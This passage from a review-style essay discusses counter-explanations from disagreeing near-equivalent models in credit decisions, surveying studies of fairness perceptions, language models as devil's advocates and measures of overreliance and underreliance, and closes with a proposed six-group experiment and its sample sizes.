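The figure could also mislead because near-equivalent models, unlike jurors who each judge the case separately, learn from the same records and repeat each other's mistakes. Recalibrating the models' probabilities, a routine adjustment, can also change the share that disagrees. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* tested this with up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets. Recalibration reduced the number of models that disagreed with the best one where the models had been badly calibrated, but it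 could increase disagreement where they had been well calibrated. An officer who reads "25% of models disagree" cannot tell that a technical choice may have changed the number.

The share is therefore most useful when shown with how often the opposing prediction was right in similar past cases: "Fifty of 200 similar models predict repayment. With splits like this, the opposing prediction was right for 30 of 100 past borrowers." *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022) indirectly supports this. It used interviews with practitioners to write guidelines for presenting models to subject experts, and found that performance figures alone are not enough for people who have to act on a model's output. When the researchers followed these guidelines, experts felt more comfortable asking questions and better able to judge the model's strengths and weaknesses. The study did not involve opposing models or measure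 how well the experts made decisions.

### What to tell the people affected

The applicant may also want to know that another model would have approved her. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 US adults on how such news affects their sense of fairness. Each participant read about an AI system for one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumors, choosing whom to audit or upgrading airline passengers, and answered four questions about its fairness. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and answered the same questions again.

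Overall, the ratings did not change significantly. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of whether the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use rose by 0.13. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* cites the survey as showing that people routinely find such arbitrariness fundamentally unfair, which is a much stronger claim than these results support.

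Participants repeatedly chose between two ways to settle a disagreement between the models. They chose to let a human expert decide in 79.5% of the comparisons that included this option, and more often when the stakes were high. They chose a random decision in only 27.9% of its comparisons, although some philosophers consider it the fairest method. Participants also disliked the usual practice, which is to keep the original model's decision and ignore the second model.

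These preferences fit a system that sends contested cases to a loan officer along with both explanations. They don't show how an applicant would react to a counter-explanation after being refused a loan herself. Nobody in the survey learned that their own case was contested, and Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would make a system seem less fair. The survey also left out the models' reasons. A refused applicant who reads a good argument for approving her may feel better informed or just more aggrieved, so a lender should set up a way for applicants to contest decisions before it shows them counter-explanations.

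### A language model as devil's advocate

A language model could produce an opposing case without a second classifier. Developers already use language models to turn lists of feature weights into readable paragraphs. Suh and colleagues think this makes explanations more persuasive without making them more informative. They cite a loan-approval experiment by He and colleagues with 306 participants, in which a conversational assistant based on a language model increased people's trust in the AI even when its predictions were wrong.

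Suh and colleagues propose that the language model should challenge the explanation instead. They list seven kinds of instruction for it. One is to give "multiple interpretations and counter-explanations", for example by pointing out that LIME and SHAP rank different features first and suggesting why. Others are to look for bias, to show which small changes would reverse the prediction, and to question the user's assumptions. Suh and colleagues have not tested these instructions, but they cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups found a language model useful as a devil's advocate against an AI's recommendations.

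Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues make a similar recommendation after their annotation study. They suggest asking the language model separately why an article might count as left, as center and as right, and then which evidence is strongest. Alternatively, a developer could give the model the same article with several differently worded prompts and show the range of answers. The researchers didn't test these displays either.

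A counter-explanation can be shown only if some near-equivalent model disagrees about the case, whereas a language model can write an objection to any prediction. For the congressional voting data, TreeFARMS found only one tree within the tolerance, but a language model would still produce a fluent argument against that tree. The reasons in a counter-explanation are the tests the disagreeing model applied, and the lender can count how often those tests led to the right answer. Running several prompts comes closer to a counter-explanation because it can reveal real disagreement between answers, but the developer would still have to measure how accurate each prompt is. In the annotation study, GPT-4 chose the publisher's label from three options for only 42% of the short news items.

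A language model can, however, raise objections that no fitted opponent can, such as that the lender never recorded job security or that few past borrowers were self-employed. Two trees trained on the same records are both limited by these gaps, and neither can reveal them. An officer might reasonably want both kinds of objection, labeled separately so that she doesn't mistake a plausible doubt for a prediction with a track record.

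The lender could also have a language model put the opposing tree's path into plain English. The text is easy to check, since every reason and number in it should appear in the path. The language model should also rewrite the reference tree's path in the same style and at the same length, or readers may favor one side because it is better written.

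## Measuring whether counter-explanations help people decide

To find out whether any of these displays helps its loan officers, a lender has to measure their decisions, and a single measure can mislead. If officers follow fewer wrong predictions once they see counter-explanations, they may have become better at spotting the model's mistakes, or they may just be following fewer predictions, right or wrong.

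### Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance

Let y be the correct answer for a case, f the model's prediction and h the person's decision. Over a set of test cases,

accuracy = share of all cases where h = y

overreliance = share of the model's wrong predictions where h = f

underreliance = share of the model's correct predictions where h ≠ f

With two classes, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer. If the model is right on a share a of the cases, then

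accuracy = a · (1 − underreliance) + (1 − a) · (1 − overreliance)

Suppose an officer decides 20 past applications, and the model is right about 12 of them. The first row below shows her results with a single explanation. The other rows show two ways her results might change when she also sees counter-explanations.

| | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | κ |
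| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One explanation | 10 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 60% | 75% | 17% | 0.6 |
| She only agrees less | 8 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 60% | 50% | 33% | 0.2 |
| She judges better | 10 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 70% | 50% | 17% | 0.4 |

Overreliance falls from 75% to 50% in both cases. When she only agrees less often, she rejects two more wrong predictions but also two more correct ones, so her accuracy stays at 60%.

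The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If she and the model agree on a share p of the cases, and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, then

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The table assumes pₑ is 50%. Kappa also falls in both cases, so a drop in kappa isn't evidence of better judgement either.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use two measures from signal detection theory that are more helpful here. Applied to reliance, let H be the share of correct predictions that a person follows and F the share of wrong ones. Then

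d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is zero for someone who follows wrong predictions as often as correct ones, and rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The criterion c is lower for someone who follows predictions more readily. In the table, d′ starts at 0.29. It rises only to 0.43 when the officer agrees less, but to 0.97 when she judges better.

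Some experiments ask people for probabilities and score the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0). A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Studies usually measure trust with a questionnaire item. Reingold and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI's suggestions, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". Such ratings are only a rough guide to behavior. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the correlation between people's trust in a system and how often they used its predictions was 0.43.

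### The hotel-review experiment

Reingold and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded anyone who failed more than one of three attention checks, which left 178 people, or about 45 in each of four groups. Participants earned $3.50, plus $1 if they got more than half of the reviews right. They received tips for spotting fake reviews and a warning that the AI was not always correct.

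Everyone judged the same 20 reviews of Chicago hotels. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers who had seen only a hotel's name and website wrote the fake ones. Everyone also saw the linear reference model's prediction for each review, which was correct for 12 of the 20. The researchers had picked these reviews from the 32 in their test set on which the linear model and its opponent, the neural network, disagreed. The opponent was therefore right on the eight reviews that the reference model got wrong.

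| Group | What participants saw with each review |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction only | The reference model's prediction |
| One explanation | The prediction and the words that supported it |
| Counter-explanation | The same, then the second model's prediction and the words that supported that |
| Both sides from one model | The prediction, with the reference model's evidence for "real" in one color and for "fake" in another |

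Reingold and colleagues first tested for any difference among the four groups with an analysis of variance, and then compared pairs of groups with one-tailed t-tests:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Overreliance | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four groups | no significant difference | differs (p = 0.007) | differs (p < 0.001) |
| Counter-explanation against one explanation | no significant loss (p > 0.05) | lower (p < 0.001) | lower (p < 0.001) |
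| Counter-explanation against both sides from one model | not reported | lower (p = 0.009) | not reported |
| One explanation against prediction only | not reported | no significant increase | no significant increase |

The second row shows the main result, which the researchers had predicted. In the third row, participants in both groups saw evidence for each answer, which makes it less likely that having more to read was the only reason people relied less on the model.

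Afterwards, the researchers gave the same reviews to 45 new people without a model's help. They were 61% accurate, about the same as the reference model. Their agreement with the model's predictions, which they had not seen, was 0.115 (kappa), compared with 0.34 for people who saw one explanation. The counter-explanation group agreed with the model about as much as the unaided people did, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews.

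### Better judgement or less agreement

Reingold and colleagues argue that the participants did not merely become more sceptical, because rejecting more correct predictions would have lowered their accuracy. But if overreliance falls and accuracy stays the same, participants must have rejected more correct predictions. With a model that is right 60% of the time, underreliance must have risen by two-thirds as much as overreliance fell.

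The kappa values give a rough idea of the size of both changes. If chance agreement was 50% and accuracy was 61% throughout, people with one explanation followed about 57% of the wrong predictions and rejected about 27% of the correct ones. Unaided people, whom the counter-explanation group resembled, followed about 43% of the wrong predictions and rejected about 36% of the correct ones. On these estimates, d′ rises only from 0.43 to 0.52, and most of the change is in the criterion.

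The accuracy test was also too weak to settle the question. If people had followed predictions 15 percentage points less often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, their accuracy would have dropped by only three points. With about 45 people per group and 20 reviews each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

Participants most likely saw two models contradict each other and went back to their own judgement. One described consulting the AI briefly and then deciding alone. This still helps people if the model would otherwise have led them to repeat its mistakes. But on these reviews, people working without the model were as accurate as the model, so they had little to gain or lose by ignoring it. They would lose more by ignoring a much more accurate model.

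The experiment also had no group that saw the second model's prediction without its reasons. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested something close to that. In three experiments, 428, 516 and 336 crowd workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative after seeing an AI prediction. Some also saw a second opinion, without an explanation. When the second opinion always appeared, overreliance fell, underreliance rose and accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from another person or another AI model. Disagreement without an explanation can therefore produce much the same pattern as the counter-explanations did.

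Lu and colleagues found that second opinions had limited benefit because they often contradicted correct AI predictions. In the third experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong predictions than comparable people without that option, and did not reject correct predictions more often. This pattern appeared only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. The comparison also covers only people who chose to ask, so the result may not extend to everyone.

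It is unclear how far the hotel-review result applies to interpretable models, because both explanations came from LIME. For the linear model, Reingold and colleagues found that the highlighted words pointed to the model's actual prediction in 97% of test reviews, but overlapped by only 56% with the words the model weighted most heavily. They did not run these checks on the opponent. Two tree paths would at least be faithful to their models, and an officer can compare "no late payments in two years" with what she knows about the applicant. Highlighted words in a hotel review give a reader much less to check. Clearer reasons might help people judge better, or they might only make both sides more persuasive.

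Experts may also react differently. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice tended to make little use of that advice, even when the AI was more accurate. For users like these, relying on AI too little may be a greater danger than relying on it too much.

### Evidence for every option

Le and colleagues ran the most encouraging of the related experiments. They gave 302 people without special expertise six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location, and asked them to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told the prediction or which price range the evidence referred to. A third group could look at the evidence for and against each price range,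 but didn't see a prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence alone | Evidence for every option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The third group's Brier score was significantly better than the first group's (p = 0.016) and the second's (p = 0.003). Its overreliance was significantly lower than the first group's, by about 21 percentage points, and its underreliance was significantly higher, by about seven points. d′ also rose from about 0.28 to 0.61, so participants were better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, in addition to agreeing with the classifier less often.

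The size of the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong, and Le and colleagues chose houses so that it was wrong on half of them. If people's rates of overreliance and underreliance stayed the same with a better model, each percentage point of overreliance would lower accuracy less, and each point of underreliance would lower it more. By the formula for accuracy, the first group would do at least as well as the third once the model was right on more than about 76% of cases. This estimate favors the third group, because with three price ranges a person can reject a wrong prediction and still choose a wrong answer.

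In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their choices in writing. People with evidence for every option mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. They also noticed when two price ranges had similar support. But for one house, all of the evidence supported "medium", and everyone in this group chose it, although the true price was high. Evidence from one model can't correct a mistake like this, but an opposing model might, if one exists.

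*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. The AI was a logistic regression, and its SHAP values, shown as charts and text, served as the evidence for and against a high income. The evaluative AI group had to click one button to see the evidence for and another to see the evidence against.

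| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Prediction only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Prediction and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst score, but the differences among the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were noisy. Even so, a rough 95% confidence interval puts evaluative AI between 0.008 better and 0.068 worse than no AI, so a large benefit is unlikely.

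About 63% of the evaluative AI group opened both sides of the evidence for all four individuals, but they may not have weighed it. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suspects that the evaluative AI group left some of the thinking to the AI.

### Other kinds of contrast

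In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. A typical explanation said that many people would choose resistance training for a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and explained why Pilates suited her better. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of cases.

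To measure learning, the researchers gave everyone five tasks without AI before the main part and five more afterwards. They adjusted the later scores for the earlier ones:

| Group | Later score without AI | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
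| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the contrast with the likely human choice learned significantly more than people who saw an ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). They also learned more than people who saw a random contrast, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.09). Accuracy during the main part was about the same with this contrast (56%) as with an ordinary explanation (58%), and overreliance did not change.

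The design explains why overreliance stayed high. These contrasts always supported the AI's choice, whereas a counter-explanation gives the case against it. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was also wrong, and usually worse, so a person who compared the two carefully had good reason to accept the AI's wrong answer. The learning result is still relevant to counter-explanations because it suggests that people learn more when the alternative is one they might have chosen themselves.

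Warren and colleagues had 208 people review eight factual claims, each with a language model's verdict and two evidence documents that they could open on the same screen to check the verdict. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

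Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.164), perhaps because people relied mainly on the documents, which they named as a basis for 68% of their decisions. People without a written explanation were the most likely to open everything. Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them.

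In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of visible disagreement. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall assessment. Others also saw two partial assessments, one from the photos and one from the specifications. The partial assessments agreed for half of the cars, but the overall assessment was equally accurate whether or not they agreed.

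| | Correct assessments followed | Wrong assessments rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Parts agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Parts disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Parts disagree, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Visible disagreement had almost no effect, while visible agreement made people follow assessments whether they were correct or wrong. For the lender, this supports the worry that officers will assume a prediction is safe when it comes without a counter-explanation. A study that tests people only on disputed cases would miss this problem.

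### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments report how often people followed correct and wrong predictions, which is enough to estimate d′:

| Experiment and condition | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mishra and colleagues: overall assessment only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Mishra and colleagues: partial assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 0.38 |
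| Le and colleagues: prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.28 |
| Le and colleagues: evidence for every option | 76% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Warren and colleagues: all groups | 73% | 36% | 0.99 |

Differences between experiments are only suggestive, because the tasks varied and these estimates use group averages. Still, d′ was highest where people could check a prediction against documents about the claim itself. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the information in their experiment described how the system had reached its assessment and added nothing about the car. A counter-explanation falls between these two kinds of information, because it can draw an officer's attention to a fact in the file that the first explanation left out but can't supply a fact the lender never recorded.

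Another difference is whether people see a recommendation. Benk and Miller tested this with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. All three groups needed less evidence than unaided people to accept a theme (their decision criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower). People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not have a significantly different criterion from the unaided group (p = 0.137). Neither overall accuracy nor d′, a measure of how well people distinguish correct themes from incorrect ones, differed significantly between groups.

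Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift in criterion, although the study's participants were not professionals.

Hiding the recommendation also has a drawback, since it increased underreliance in Le and colleagues' experiment. As a compromise, a lender that uses counter-explanations could show both models' predictions and reasons without saying which model is in use, though nobody appears to have tested this.

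The experiments also differ in who chose the alternative. Reingold and colleagues picked only reviews on which the opponent disagreed, and it was right on 40% of them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the alternative to a wrong AI choice was never right. Le and colleagues' participants could look at every option, so the correct one was always among them. A counter-explanation can improve decisions only if the opponent is right often enough and people can tell when it is right.

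Effort probably matters as well. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, and people with only a recommendation averaged 28.9. Kornowicz's participants had to click to see their evidence, while Le and colleagues, according to Kornowicz, showed some evidence by default. But small obstacles don't always stop people. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time.

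### A study that would isolate the effect

An experiment on counter-explanations needs to separate the opposing model's reasons from the mere fact that another model disagrees. It also needs to compare them with contrary evidence from the first model. The reference model and its opponents should be points scores, because a tree has no separate reasons for its runner-up class. Participants would decide past loan applications with known outcomes, in one of six groups:

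| Group | What participants see besides the file | What a comparison with group 6 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No model | Nothing | Whether the whole display helps |
| 2. One explanation | The prediction and the points for it | Whether adding the counter-explanation helps |
| 3. Bare disagreement | The same, and a second model's opposing prediction | Whether the opponent's reasons matter |
| 4. Runner-up | The same as group 2, and the first model's points for the other answer | Whether a second model is necessary |
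| 5. Random opponent | The same as group 2, and the reasons of an opposing model drawn at random from the Rashomon set | Whether it matters which opponent the lender chooses |
| 6. Strongest opponent | The same as group 2, and the reasons of the opposing model with the lowest loss | – |

Groups 4, 5 and 6 should see the same number of contrary reasons in the same layout. Each person would decide 16 disputed applications and eight undisputed ones, in random order. The disputed applications should include the reference model's mistakes at their natural rate. If the researchers add more mistakes, as Reingold and colleagues did, the counter-explanations will look more useful than they would be in practice.

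The main outcome should be accuracy on the disputed applications, because overreliance can fall without any improvement in judgement. The researchers should also report overreliance, underreliance, decision time, reported trust and accuracy on the undisputed applications. To test whether people discriminate better, they can fit

P(follow) = Φ(β₀ + β₁·correct + β₂·counter + β₃·counter·correct + person + case)

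where Φ is the inverse of Z, "correct" is 1 if the prediction is right, and "counter" is 1 if the person sees a counter-explanation. The coefficient β₂ measures how the display changes people's tendency to follow wrong predictions, and β₃ measures the change in d′. The last two terms allow for differences between people and between cases.

The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

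where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across people, Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and the power. Mishra and colleagues' participants made 16 decisions each, and σ was 0.115. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Comparing group 6 with each of groups 2 to 5 means four tests, so each should use a significance level of 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Then z₁ is 2.50, z₂ is 0.84 and n is 118, which makes 708 people in all six groups.

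The difference between the strongest opponent and a random one may well be smaller. The study would need 328 people per group, or 1,968 in total, to detect a three-point difference. The researchers could save money by dropping some groups, but the comparisons with a single explanation and with bare disagreement are essential.

Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few cases. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the cars varied greatly in difficulty, but the participants hardly differed in skill. Suppose the benefit of a counter-explanation varies across applications with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone sees the same 20 disputed applications, the choice of applications alone adds a standard error of about 3.4 points to the estimated benefit. If each person instead sees a random 16 from a pool of 200, that error falls to about 1.1 points.

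Loan officers are harder to recruit than crowd workers, so a follow-up with experts could compare only groups 2 and 6 and have each officer work under both conditions. With one test at the usual 0.05 level, 84 officers would be enough to detect a five-point difference, instead of 168 in two separate groups, but each officer would have to decide twice as many applications. Half the officers should start with a single explanation and half with counter-explanations, because officers who have seen two models disagree may trust the first model less for the rest of the study.
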